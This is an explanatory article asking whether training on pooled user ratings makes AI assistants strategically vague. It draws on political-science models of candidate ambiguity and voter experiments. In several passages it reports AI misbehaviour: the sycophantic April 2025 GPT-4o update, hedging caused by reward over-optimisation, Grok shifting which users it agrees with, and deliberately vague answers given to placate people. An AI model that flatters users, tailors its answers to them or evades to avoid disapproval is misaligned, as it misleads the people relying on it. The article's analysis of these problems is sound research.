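# Do AI assistants rated by millions of users become strategically vague?

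## What is strategic vagueness, and how do users' ratings shape an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that answer questions in conversation. Their developers train them partly on ratings. People compare or score answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), and many of those users ask about politics, where hardly any answer pleases everyone.

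Strategic vagueness means leaving a position unclear to avoid losing approval, rather than because the speaker is unsure. Political scientists have explained why some candidates for office do this when they need votes from people who disagree with one another. Assistants that learn from the approval of people who disagree might also learn to hedge and evade.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks, "Should our city introduce rent control?" An assistant could reply in any of the following ways.

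- The clear answer: "Yes. The city should cap yearly rent increases. People who already live here need protection now, and new building will take years to bring rents down."
- The calibrated answer: "Rent control very probably lowers rents in the homes it covers; 56 of 65 studies find that. It probably also reduces construction (11 of 16 studies) and raises rents in the homes it leaves out (14 of 17). I am much less sure how large these effects would be in your city."
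- The balanced answer: "The National Multifamily Housing Council, speaking for the apartment industry, argues that rent control deepens housing shortages, makes housing less affordable and holds renters back. Tenants in two Massachusetts counties wanted a rent-control initiative, and were angry when the state's highest court ruled it unconstitutional in June 2026. Such laws aim to keep rents at a level tenants can bear."
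- The vague answer: "Rent control is a complex issue that people feel strongly about. It may help in some situations and cause problems in others, so a city should weigh its options carefully and find the approach that suits its community."

The study counts come from Kholodilin's *Rent Control* (2024), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a market-oriented think tank. It summarises a longer review in the *Journal of Housing Economics*, *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024). Leaving out unpublished studies hardly changes the proportions. Of the 42 published studies, 37 find lower rents in controlled homes. The industry's position is from Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, and the tenants' reaction is from Schofield and Ferland's *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure* (2026).

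Even a perfect tally of studies would not settle the "should" in the user's question. For example, rent control seems to raise home ownership (13 of 22 studies), but Kholodilin treats whether that is good as a question of political values. So the calibrated answer settles part of the user's question and leaves the value judgment to the user.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "some argue" or "it depends". Counting hedges will not distinguish the calibrated answer from the vague one, because both contain them. Broader measures have a similar problem. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality across languages, uses a five-point hedging scale that runs from a direct argument without caveats to a reply whose position a reader can hardly make out. The scale counts opposing arguments as hedging, so the balanced answer would probably score near the top, close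 to the vague one. Hedges also have a social use. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts them as a merit, on the grounds that a softened claim makes the other person less inclined to argue. If so, a hedge can win goodwill from a listener who disagrees, regardless of the evidence.

Calibrated uncertainty is expressed doubt that matches how often the speaker is wrong. Language models fall well short of it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges still carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Removing hedges from an assistant's replies would make its calibration worse.

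The rent-control question is incomplete because it doesn't specify the city or the kind of law. Answering "it depends" is informative if the reply names what the answer depends on, but models seldom do this. When *Wrong with Confidence* tested questions with a missing referent, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

A noncommittal answer either discusses a question without answering it or taking a position, or openly refuses to answer. Timoneda uses a similar rule, scoring an answer without a position as a refusal. Balanced answers and vague answers are both noncommittal in this sense. An answer can be noncommittal without containing a single hedge. In an example from *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a politician was asked in June 2006 for a specific target for reducing violence and replied, "Enough for the Government to succeed." A program trained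 to detect evasion misclassified this as a clear reply because it sounded so assertive.

Whether vagueness is strategic depends on its cause. A political candidate has a motive for being vague, but an assistant's vagueness can be strategic without one, as long as training rewarded vague replies over more informative ones the model could have given. An assistant could also give the same reply because it doesn't know the answer, so a single reply isn't enough to identify the cause.

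Of the four replies, only the vague one is a worry. A user can dispute the clear answer, plan around the calibrated one, and follow up the parties that the balanced one names. The vague answer leaves the user where they started, or slightly worse off, since it suggests that the evidence is evenly split when on some points it is not. It is also the one reply that gives nobody a reason to object. Anthropic calls this "epistemic cowardice" in the constitution it wrote for its assistant, Claude, and defines it as "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". In the same document, Anthropic lets Claude keep its opinions to itself and asks it by default not to volunteer political ones. On this view, an assistant can openly decline to take a side and still be honest.

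### Positions on a line

Political scientists often draw a policy dispute as a line. In a dispute over rent control, for example, 0 could be "no limits on rent" and 10 "a freeze on all rents." Each voter has an ideal point, the position that voter likes best, and votes for whichever candidate is closer to it.

Suppose five voters have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and two candidates want only to win. If one candidate stands at 2 and the other at 7, the candidate at 2 wins by three votes to two. The loser can win over the voter at 4 by moving from 7 to 5, but the rival can then win that voter back by moving from 2 to 4. Once both candidates stand at 4, neither can gain by moving, because a step in either direction gives the other a majority. The voter at 4 is the median voter, with as many voters on one side as on the other. The average ideal point, 5, does not affect where the candidates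 end up. The economist Anthony Downs made this median voter result famous in 1957. It assumes a single line, two candidates, and voters who all turn out and choose the nearer candidate.

The result predicts moderation, and a moderate position can be clear. When both candidates announce 4, perhaps a cap on yearly increases, every voter knows what they stand for. An assistant under the same pressure would recommend a moderate cap, which is also a clear position. Formal models need a further assumption to predict vagueness, such as that voters are risk-acceptant, meaning they prefer a gamble over positions to the average of those positions for certain (risk-averse voters prefer the average).

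### How ratings reach an assistant

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model on example questions and answers until it replies to questions instead of merely continuing the text. Next, people compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

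In the comparison step a rater sees a question with two answers and marks the better one. Some developers offer a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they usually boil it down to a simple choice before training. Suppose the raters are comparing the clear answer on rent control with the vague one. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices through this formula:

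$$P(\text{clear preferred to vague}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{clear}} - r_{\text{vague}})}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If the clear answer scores one point higher, raters choose it 73% of the time. The formula includes the question and both answers but not the rater, so a landlord's choice and a tenant's choice feed into the same score. These are pooled ratings, meaning judgments from many people combined without recording who gave which. Lambert says it is still an open question whether to treat disagreement among raters as noise or as information.

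The last step is policy optimisation, where "policy" means the model that writes the answers. The assistant produces several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose a clear and a vague answer start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the vague one 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 55% of the time. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the vague answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so the assistant would give it 88% of the time.

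If training optimises the score still further, the score keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and lists uninformative answers, including hedging, among its common signs in early chat models. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, and Lambert adds that nobody has settled which fault in training produces these signs.

Professional annotators, following a developer's instructions, produce much of the comparison data. Ordinary users give their judgments in deployed products, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and side-by-side choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such judgments shaped an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company added a reward signal based on thumbs data to the signals it already used in training. It also tested the new version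 with a small group of users and released it partly because they liked it.

The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and concluded that user feedback had likely amplified the problem. Sycophancy differs from vagueness. A sycophantic assistant might tell a tenant "yes" and a landlord "no". This is a form of tailoring, which means giving users different answers according to what they seem to believe.

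AI models now supply many of the ratings too. A developer shows a model two answers and asks which is better, or has it mark one answer against a list of criteria. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but have more systematic bias. If an AI judge favoured caveats, that preference would affect the whole dataset, and it would not be caused by disagreement between landlords and tenants. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI ratings the leading developers use.

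Company rules and system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, also shape answers. A system prompt works without retraining, and OpenAI used one to tone down the April update before the withdrawal was complete. The effects of rules and ratings are also hard to separate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes starting with the principles in the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, and then using thumbs data to teach models how to apply them.

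### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that ratings make assistants strategically vague combines four claims. Each can be tested, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Users disagree. People who rate answers about rent control want different replies, strongly enough to affect their ratings. Researchers can check this by having people with known views rate the same answers.
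2. Pooled ratings favour vague answers. The reward model scores the vague answer above the clear one, and above the calibrated and balanced ones too. Disagreement alone does not guarantee this: if every tenant picks "yes" over the vague answer, and an equal number of landlords all pick the vague answer over "yes", the two replies tie.
3. Training amplifies the preference. The assistant gives vague answers more often after optimisation than before, and more often the longer optimisation runs. Saved copies of a model from different points in training would show it.
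4. Deployed models grow vaguer. Later releases answer the same questions more vaguely than earlier ones did, and ratings, rather than a rewritten company rule, account for the change.

The last claim is about drift, which is a change in behaviour over training steps or successive releases, rather than the level of vagueness at one time. A company rule that never changed could keep an assistant noncommittal for years without any drift. In Timoneda's experiment, Gemma, a Google model, declined to take a position on abortion with every kind of user. That is a high level of noncommittal answers, but it doesn't show whether earlier versions of Gemma were more forthcoming.

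Detecting drift requires asking at least two releases the same questions and scoring their answers the same way. Timoneda compared releases of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, in this way. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones. Grok had drifted in which users it agreed with, which is a separate matter from how vague it was.

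## When does a vague position win votes in theory?

The median voter result explains why two candidates might settle on the same position, but not why either would be vague about it. Candidates often are. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) give the example of the 1828 presidential election in the United States, when a platform of ambiguity helped Andrew Jackson unite voters with diverse views and win. ("Ambiguity" is the usual word for vagueness in political science.)

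In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Downs gave two reasons for candidates to be vague. One is that a candidate who has promised little can choose freely once in office without losing credibility. The other is that ambiguity "increases the number of voters to whom a party may appeal." *Ambiguity in Election Games* (Aragonès and Postlewaite, 1999) opens with that passage. The second reason is puzzling because voters who dislike uncertainty should prefer a candidate who states a position.

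The penalty for vagueness is easy to work out. Suppose a voter's loss is the squared distance between the voter's ideal point, $v$, and the policy that the winner carries out. If a vague candidate's policy could land in several places, with average $m$, the voter's expected loss is

$$(m - v)^2 + \text{variance}$$

where the variance measures how widely the possible policies spread around their average. A candidate who simply announces $m$ has a variance of zero, so every voter, whatever their ideal point, prefers that candidate to a vague one with the same average. Voters like these are risk-averse. Real voters seem to be somewhat risk-averse on average too, according to the survey studies that Callander and Wilson (2008) cite in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*.

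### Voters who prefer a gamble

*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) gave the first full answer to the puzzle. It treats a vague platform as a lottery over positions, each with some probability of becoming policy. For example, suppose three voters have ideal points at -1, 0 and 1. The incumbent stands at 0. The challenger is vague, and voters think -1 and 1 are equally likely to become policy if the challenger wins. The outcome depends on how quickly a voter's loss grows as policy moves away from the voter's ideal point.

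| Voter's ideal point | Loss from the incumbent | Loss from the challenger, if loss is distance squared | Loss from the challenger, if loss is the square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |

With squared distance, the voter at 1 has an even chance of losing nothing or losing 4, for an average loss of 2. With the incumbent, that voter loses only 1. The same is true for the voter at -1, and the incumbent is already ideal for the voter at 0, so the incumbent wins all three votes.

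If loss is the square root of distance, the voter at 1 faces an even chance of losing nothing or losing 1.41, which averages 0.71. The voters at both ends now prefer the challenger, who wins by two votes to one. These voters are risk-acceptant. Any policy other than their own disappoints them, and a more distant one is not much worse, so they will take a chance on getting what they want. If loss were equal to distance, the voters at -1 and 1 would be indifferent between the candidates.

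Shepsle shows that, in general, a vague challenger can beat an incumbent at the median if a majority of voters are risk-acceptant over a range of policies around the median. He argues that Downs missed this condition because he considered only voters' ideal points, and not how their satisfaction falls with distance from those points. In the example, the three voters' ideal points stay the same, but changing the loss rule reverses the result.

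The result also relies on an unequal contest, in which Shepsle's incumbent has to take a single position and the challenger has to be vague. Downs (1957) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that a governing party has to act when a decision comes up, while the opposition can wait, so the restriction makes some sense. But incumbents can be evasive too, and Shepsle conceded that the restriction was somewhat arbitrary.

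Even with this restriction, an incumbent who can move is harder to beat. Suppose voters' loss is the square root of distance and the incumbent moves from 0 to 0.6. The voter at 1 now expects a loss of 0.63 from the incumbent and 0.71 from the challenger. The voter at 0 expects 0.77 from the incumbent and 1 from the challenger, so the incumbent wins both votes. The challenger can prevent this by switching to a lottery with a 50% chance of 0 and a 25% chance each of -1 and 1. The voter at 0 then expects a loss of 0.5 from the challenger and the other two expect 0.85, and wherever the incumbent stands, at least two of the three prefer the challenger. But Shepsle notes that in some contests neither candidate has a platform that is sure to win. Each can then counter any platform the other picks, so the contest has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of platforms that neither candidate could gain by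 changing.

Vagueness is even harder to explain if both candidates can choose freely. According to Aragonès and Postlewaite, Peter Fishburn proved in 1972 that no lottery can beat every other platform in a majority vote. If two candidates care only about winning and can each choose any platform, clear or vague, no equilibrium has a vague winner. A theory of vagueness therefore has to explain both why voters would accept a vague candidate and why a rival could not take advantage of the vagueness.

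### Risk-averse voters who still choose the vague candidate

Aragonès and Postlewaite show why voters might choose a vague candidate, using an election about which of three equally sized cities should be a country's capital. Everyone wants their own city to win and only slightly prefers the closer of the other two. If one candidate is committed to a particular city, the rival should rule that city out and refuse to choose between the other two. Residents of those two cities will all vote for the rival, who offers them some hope of their first choice. The vague candidate gets two-thirds of the vote, even if the committed candidate's city would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

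Suppose each voter gives a value of 1 to their first choice, 0 to their last, and $x$ to the one in between. At worst, the vague candidate offers a voter an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5, while the committed candidate offers $x$ for certain. The voter takes the gamble if $x$ is below 0.5. Aragonès and Postlewaite call such preferences intense, and they argue that the voters need not enjoy risk. On a line, a candidate could offer the average of two positions for certain, but there is no average of two cities. Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton (2015), in *Electoral Ambiguity and Political Representation*, still class this as a model of risk-loving voters, and the inequality is the same in both cases. But strong attachment to one option is more plausible than a taste for gambling, especially on questions where the options do not form a line.

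Aragonès and Postlewaite deal with the rival by assuming that voters already know something about each candidate. A candidate who privately favours one city can make voters doubt this, but cannot persuade them that the chance of choosing it is zero. This limits both candidates' platforms and makes an equilibrium with a vague winner possible. If the candidates also don't know how strongly voters feel, and neither can lower the perceived chance of choosing their own favourite to 50% or below, both will be as vague as they can.

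Candidates have a reason to be clear when a majority of voters share a first choice, because a candidate who promises it cannot lose. They also have a reason to be clear when there are many parties. Suppose the smallest group of voters with a common first choice makes up 10% of the electorate, and 11 parties are competing for vote share. At least one party must get less than 10%. If any party were vague, that small party could gain by promising some neglected group exactly what it wants. Once every group has a party of its own, nobody has a reason to vote for a vague one. Adding more options can let vague parties win votes again, because there may then be more groups than parties.

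Voters may also misread a vague candidate in that candidate's favour. *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Jensen, 2007) models a vague platform as a range of policies from which the winner must choose one. Voters who like the candidate for other reasons, such as personality, expect a policy near their own view, while voters who dislike the candidate expect one far from it. Psychologists call this projection. In one version of the model, a voter who likes the candidate believes with probability $\lambda$ that the candidate will choose the policy in the range closest to the voter's ideal point. Otherwise the voter thinks every policy in the range is equally likely.

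Suppose the three voters from the earlier example, whose losses equal squared distance, all like the challenger. The incumbent is at 0 and the challenger announces "somewhere between -0.2 and 0.2". If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the voters at -1 and 1 each expect a loss of 0.94 from the challenger and 1 from the incumbent, so the challenger wins both their votes even though they are risk-averse. If the challenger instead announced "somewhere between -1 and 1", they would expect a loss of 1.07 and stay with the incumbent. As the range widens, the added loss from uncertainty eventually exceeds the reduction from wishful thinking.

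The incumbent can still win back the voters at 0 and 1 by moving to 0.04. But if $\lambda$ is 0.5, no clear position wins more than one of the three voters, so the vague challenger is sure to win. With a full electorate and squared losses, Jensen puts the dividing line at a $\lambda$ of about 0.43. Jensen (2005) first tried a different model of projection in *Can Ambiguity in Electoral Competition be Explained by Projection Effects*, which also requires projection to be strong. These guarantees apply to a candidate whom most voters like and none dislike, against a rival whom nobody likes. When projection is weaker, even a candidate whom everyone likes may have no sure way to win, and the model has no equilibrium.

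The assumption is open to question. Jensen cites a review by Jon Krosnick, who concluded that researchers had not yet convincingly shown that projection exists. People might instead simply like candidates who agree with them. Projection can also lose votes, since people who dislike a vague candidate will imagine that the candidate holds positions they oppose.

Callander and Wilson offer a different reason for risk-averse voters to accept vagueness: people judge candidates partly by comparison. In their model a voter scores each candidate directly, by squared distance, and then adjusts the score according to how the candidate compares with the rival. The adjustment for a candidate is

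$$\delta \left( \frac{\text{rival's distance}}{\text{rival's distance} + \text{candidate's distance}} - \frac{1}{2} \right)$$

where $\delta$ is the weight the voter puts on comparison. Because the formula uses a ratio, a gap between candidates matters more when they are close to the voter. Candidates at distances 1 and 2 seem very different, while candidates at 99 and 100 seem much the same.

In the three-voter example, the voter at 1 compares the incumbent at 0 with each of the challenger's possible policies. If the policy is 1, the bracket equals 1/2 in the challenger's favour. If it is -1, the bracket equals -1/6. The challenger's average is 1/6 and the incumbent's is -1/6, so the challenger gains $\delta/3$ from the comparison. The direct scores favour the incumbent by 1, as before. The voter at 1 therefore chooses the vague challenger if $\delta$ is greater than 3, and so does the voter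 at -1. Each pays more attention to the chance that the challenger will adopt their preferred policy than to the chance of a distant policy.

Callander and Wilson then let both candidates choose their platforms, with three groups of voters at -1, 0 and 1. Each candidate may announce one position or leave two open. If $\delta$ is 0.39 or less, both candidates are clear. If $\delta$ is between about 0.41 and 3.96, both are vague, and each leaves open the median position and another on their own side. Outside these ranges there is no stable outcome.

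Voters are worse off when candidates are vague, even though the voters' own taste for vagueness causes it. When $\delta$ is 0.5, the average loss of the voters at 0, measured by squared distance, is 0.22 if candidates can be vague and 0.125 if they have to be clear. A rule requiring clear platforms would make all three groups better off.

### Candidates who want more than votes

Callander and Wilson's candidates care about policy as well as winning, and the vague equilibrium depends on this. If they cared only about winning, either could do better by copying the other's platform and shifting one of its positions slightly towards the median, so no vague platform would survive. Caring about policy makes candidates reluctant to undercut each other in this way. Other models go further and explain vagueness entirely by what candidates want.

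Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, take up Downs's point about freedom in office. Each candidate first chooses an ideology, which is a point on a line, and then how wide a range of policies around it to leave open. A range that extends a distance $a$ on either side gives the winner a payoff of $k + a^2$, where $k$ is the value of winning itself. Voters are risk-averse, so they dislike wide ranges. The candidates know only that the median voter is somewhere between 0 and 1.

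If $k$ is above 33/16, or about 2.06, both candidates choose 0.5 and commit to it exactly. If $k$ is below 4/3, one chooses -0.25 and the other 1.25, and each leaves open a range extending $a = \sqrt{9/2 - k}$ on either side. When $k$ is 1, for example, one range runs from about -2.1 to 1.6 and the other from about -0.6 to 3.1. Most of each range overlaps with the other, so voters have little idea which policy they would get from either candidate. If $k$ is between 4/3 and 33/16, both outcomes are possible.

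The candidates choose different ideologies for the same reason that two shops might open at opposite ends of a street. Neighbouring shops have to match each other's prices, while shops further apart can both charge more. Similarly, candidates with the same ideology would have to compete by making firmer promises, while candidates with different ideologies can both stay vague, which they like and voters put up with. This only works if they choose their ideologies before choosing how vague to be. If they chose both together, each would gain by moving towards the other's ideology.

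A politician in office can be vague through actions as well as words. In *The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1987), a governing party serves one term, faces an election and, if it wins, serves a last term in which it does what it really wants. Voters try to infer what that is from the results of the first term. The party can use precise methods, which let voters infer its aims, or imprecise ones, whose results depend partly on chance. Acting moderately would fool nobody if the methods were precise, so the party might as well follow its own preferences. But when the methods are imprecise, a moderate first term can make voters think the party is more moderate than it is. For some values of the model's parameters, the party prefers to be imprecise, even if voters are slightly risk-averse.

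Alesina and Cukierman also show when this incentive disappears. A party that doesn't care about the future gains nothing by hiding its aims, and one that cares only about winning should be as precise as possible if voters are risk-averse. In their model, a party benefits from vagueness only because it wants both to stay in office and to carry out policies the median voter may not like.

### Leaving the issue out

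All the models so far assume that voters try to guess a vague candidate's position. Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, doubted this. Candidates rarely present voters with anything like a set of positions and probabilities, and Page thought Shepsle's risk-acceptant majority might not exist. Page suggested that candidates are vague to draw attention away from issues that divide voters and towards goals that nearly all voters share, such as peace, prosperity and honest government.

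In this theory, a voter adds up the value of a candidate's stands on different issues, weighted by how much the candidate emphasises each. Suppose a shared goal is worth 1 to each of the three voters, and a clear stand at 0 on a divisive issue is worth 0 to the voter at 0 and -1 to the voters at -1 and 1. A candidate who gives the two issues equal emphasis scores 0.5 with the middle voter and 0 with the other two. A rival who talks only about the shared goal scores 1 with all three and wins every vote. The rival wins by keeping the divisive issue out of voters' minds, not by offering a gamble on it, so risk plays no part. Shepsle quotes a blunt version of the same advice from the 1920 presidential campaign, when the party boss Boies Penrose wanted Warren Harding kept at home because somebody on a tour would ask Harding questions and he would try to answer them.

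Penrose's worry is also the theory's weak point, because candidates can't fully control what a campaign is about. Page accepted that candidates usually have to give divisive issues some attention, and that voters might value a specific answer for its own sake. Basu and Knowles (2018) model the second possibility. In their model, voters punish a party when they are unsure where it stands, especially if the issue is prominent. A party may then do best to campaign on an issue that doesn't favour it, because talking about the issue makes the party's position clearer. Page's theory and this model therefore imply opposite strategies for a divisive issue that voters are already thinking about.

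### When vagueness serves voters

Kartik and colleagues describe a case in which voters should want some vagueness, because the best policy depends on circumstances that the winner learns only after taking office. With rent control, for example, the right limit might depend on how much new housing builders are planning. A candidate who promises a range instead of an exact limit can still adjust the limit after learning this.

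The danger is that the winner will use this freedom for other purposes. In the model, circumstances are a number between -1 and 1, and voters want the policy to match that number. Each candidate prefers a policy some distance to the left or right of it, called the candidate's bias. Voters do best if the candidate promises a range of policies with a limit on the side of the bias. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's 2008 promise not to raise taxes on families earning less than \$250,000, which left much of tax policy open but ruled out what many voters would have feared most.

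Suppose all circumstances are equally likely and a right-leaning candidate has a bias of 0.3. If the candidate has to commit to a single policy, the best one is 0, and the voters' average loss, in squared distance, is 0.33. If the candidate is completely free, the loss is 0.09. If the candidate can choose any policy from -0.7 to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.07. Complete freedom is best for voters only when the candidate has no bias, and an exact promise is best only when the bias is 1 or more.

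Two equally biased candidates each offer the range that suits voters best, but a less biased candidate can win without doing so. Suppose the rival in this example has a bias of 0.4. Even the rival's most attractive range leaves voters with a loss of 0.12, so the candidate with a bias of 0.3 can demand complete freedom and still win. That candidate wins because they are more moderate, despite being vaguer. Anyone who compared winners with losers might wrongly conclude that vagueness attracts votes.

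Voters would do even better with a candidate who could promise a particular policy for each possible circumstance, because the policy would fit the circumstances and the winner would have no freedom to abuse. Kartik and colleagues assume that candidates can't make such detailed promises. An assistant can often do something similar by saying what its answer depends on and what it would be in each case. If it does, the need for flexibility no longer justifies being vague.

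Candidates may also put off announcing policies while they learn about the voters. Jensen's review of earlier work describes a model by Adam Meirowitz (2005) in which candidates do this during a party's primaries, which gives their eventual opponents less to respond to.

### The conditions compared

Disagreement among voters doesn't make vagueness inevitable in any of these models. The same spread of ideal points may produce clear candidates or vague ones, depending on how voters feel about risk, how they compare candidates and what the candidates want. The models also assume that all voters hear the same platform, so a candidate can't privately promise tenants one thing and landlords another. Where the conditions in the table don't cover a case, the model may have no stable outcome, or the result may depend on further details.

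| Model | Predicts vagueness when | Predicts clarity when |
|---|---|---|
| Shepsle | A majority of voters are risk-acceptant around the median, and a vague challenger faces an incumbent who stands there | Voters are risk-averse |
| Aragonès and Postlewaite | Voters care far more about their first choice than their second, no option is the first choice of a majority, and candidates can leave enough doubt about their own favourite | A majority share a first choice, or there are enough parties to court every group |
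| Jensen | A widely liked candidate faces a rival whom nobody likes, and voters strongly project their own views onto candidates they like | Neither candidate has enough goodwill to beat a rival at the median |
| Callander and Wilson | Voters give comparison between candidates a weight of about 0.41 to 3.96, and candidates care about policy | The weight is 0.39 or less |
| Aragonès and Neeman | Candidates value freedom in office highly compared with winning ($k$ below 4/3) | Winning matters much more than freedom ($k$ above 33/16) |
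| Alesina and Cukierman | A governing party wants both re-election and its own policies, and voters are at most slightly risk-averse (for some parameter values) | The party cares only about winning and voters are risk-averse, or the party doesn't care about the future |
| Page | Candidates can turn attention from a divisive issue to goals that everyone shares | Candidates can't avoid the issue, and voters value specific answers |
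| Kartik and colleagues | The winner will learn something useful in office, and at least one candidate's bias is below 1 | Both candidates have a bias of 1 or more |

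## Do real voters reward vague candidates?

Election results are a poor guide to whether vagueness wins votes. Candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences who won't mind, which can hide how many votes vagueness would lose with other audiences. Voters also learn more about the candidates they like, so the ones they dislike seem vaguer to them, which makes vagueness look more harmful than it is. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) avoided both problems in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* by inventing candidates and varying how precisely they stated their positions.

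### Candidates who leave the amount open

In August 2007, a representative sample of 1,001 American adults placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between pairs of candidates. One candidate took a single point on the scale, such as a medium decrease. The other covered three points, either by promising to increase or decrease services without saying by how much, or by taking a vague position nearer the middle. Half the participants saw candidates identified by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

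Across all the contests, participants chose the vague candidate half the time on average, with or without party labels. The candidates' distance from the voter mattered much more than vagueness. Without labels, the vague candidate's share was 4% when the middle of their range was at least four points further from the voter than the rival's position, and 94% when it was at least four points closer.

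The average combines two opposite reactions to vagueness, which appear when the candidates were equally close to the voter. If a voter wants services kept as they are, one candidate might propose a medium decrease and the other an increase of unstated size. The middle of the vague range is a medium increase, so the two are equally far from the voter, on opposite sides. In contests like this, 64% chose the vague candidate. Only 32% did when the precise candidate stood at the exact middle of the vague candidate's range. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that participants in the second kind of contest took the neutrally worded description of the vague candidate as criticism, since nothing else distinguished the candidates.

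Participants also faced some contests twice, once with the vague candidate and once with a precise candidate at the middle of the same range. Without party labels, 39 of the 207 people who had rejected the precise version accepted the vague one, and 35 of the 275 who had accepted the precise version rejected the vague one. Vagueness therefore gained a net 0.8% of the vote, which could easily be chance. With party labels, the gain was 2.1%. The figure without labels excludes the contests in which vagueness did worst, because the two candidates in those contests would have been identical if both were precise.

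Attitudes to risk explain some of the choices. Without party labels, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. Most participants said they liked risks or had no preference either way. Shepsle's theory needs a majority who like risks, and this group falls short of that because it includes people with no preference. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though this estimate is less certain. With party labels, both effects shrank to about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

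When the precise candidate held exactly the voter's position, the voter had nothing to gain by gambling on the vague candidate, yet 25% still chose the vague one. Mistakes probably explain some of these choices, but Tomz and Van Houweling had found an error rate of only 15.5% in earlier work. They suggest that some voters value flexibility for its own sake.

### Why vagueness helps most within a party

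Tomz and Van Houweling also asked participants where they thought a vague candidate really stood. Participants placed candidates from their own party 0.32 points closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range. The range extended one point either side of its middle, so this is about a third of the largest possible shift. They placed candidates from the opposing party 0.11 points further away than the middle, a difference that could be due to chance.

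General wishful thinking can't explain this, because independents placed vague candidates almost exactly in the middle, and so did party supporters when the candidates had no labels. A more likely explanation is projection, which *Everything to Everyone* (Somer-Topcu, 2014) applies to party supporters. Disagreeing with your own party is uncomfortable, and you can avoid the discomfort by assuming that the party agrees with you, which is easy when its promises are vague. Voters who already oppose a candidate don't have this discomfort, so they have less reason to misread what the candidate says. The experiment did not test this explanation, and because only 149 people judged opposing candidates, it could have missed a small bias against those candidates.

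The votes followed the same pattern. Among members of the candidate's own party, vagueness gained 7 of the 14 votes the candidate would otherwise have lost, and lost 1 of the 100 the candidate would otherwise have won. Among members of the other party, it gained 4 votes and lost 4. The net gain within the candidate's party was 5.3 percentage points, but it comes from eight people changing their votes.

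### Candidates who avoid the question

The vague candidates in this experiment usually said which direction they would go in, as real ones do. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about tax levels from debates in the 2008 presidential campaign. Of these, 48% were specific, 41% gave a direction without an amount, and only 1% left the direction completely open. Candidates might avoid total vagueness because voters punish it.

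*Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (Tiemann, 2025) tested this with 1,593 German voters and two unnamed parties on an 11-point left-right scale. In most contests, a diagram showed one party at a single point and the other across three points. In another, a written description said one party's leaders had avoided taking positions on the main campaign issues. The table gives the share of voters who chose the vague option in each study.

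| Contest | Tomz and Van Houweling, no party labels | Tomz and Van Houweling, party labels | Tiemann, no party labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally far from the voter, on opposite sides | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| Precise option at the middle of the vague range | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| Precise option there, and also at the voter's own position | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| Vague option avoids taking positions | not tested | not tested | 25% |

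Like the American voters on average, the German voters were indifferent to a range, but they showed neither of the opposite reactions that cancelled out in the American average. They strongly disliked evasion. Tiemann estimates that an evasive party would have to be about two points closer to the voter than its rival to be chosen as often. A party whose factions were still fighting over its direction did almost as badly, with 70.8% of voters choosing its precise rival.

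Even a range may lose votes if somebody calls it unclear. In one version, Tiemann described the three-point range in words, adding that there was "some amount of unclarity" about the party's direction, and 40.2% chose that party. That is about ten points below an even split, which is the fairer benchmark because the design put the precise party on the left or right at random. Tiemann considers the description harmless because a separate group had split 60.5% to 39.5% between two precise parties, but that split was between left and right.

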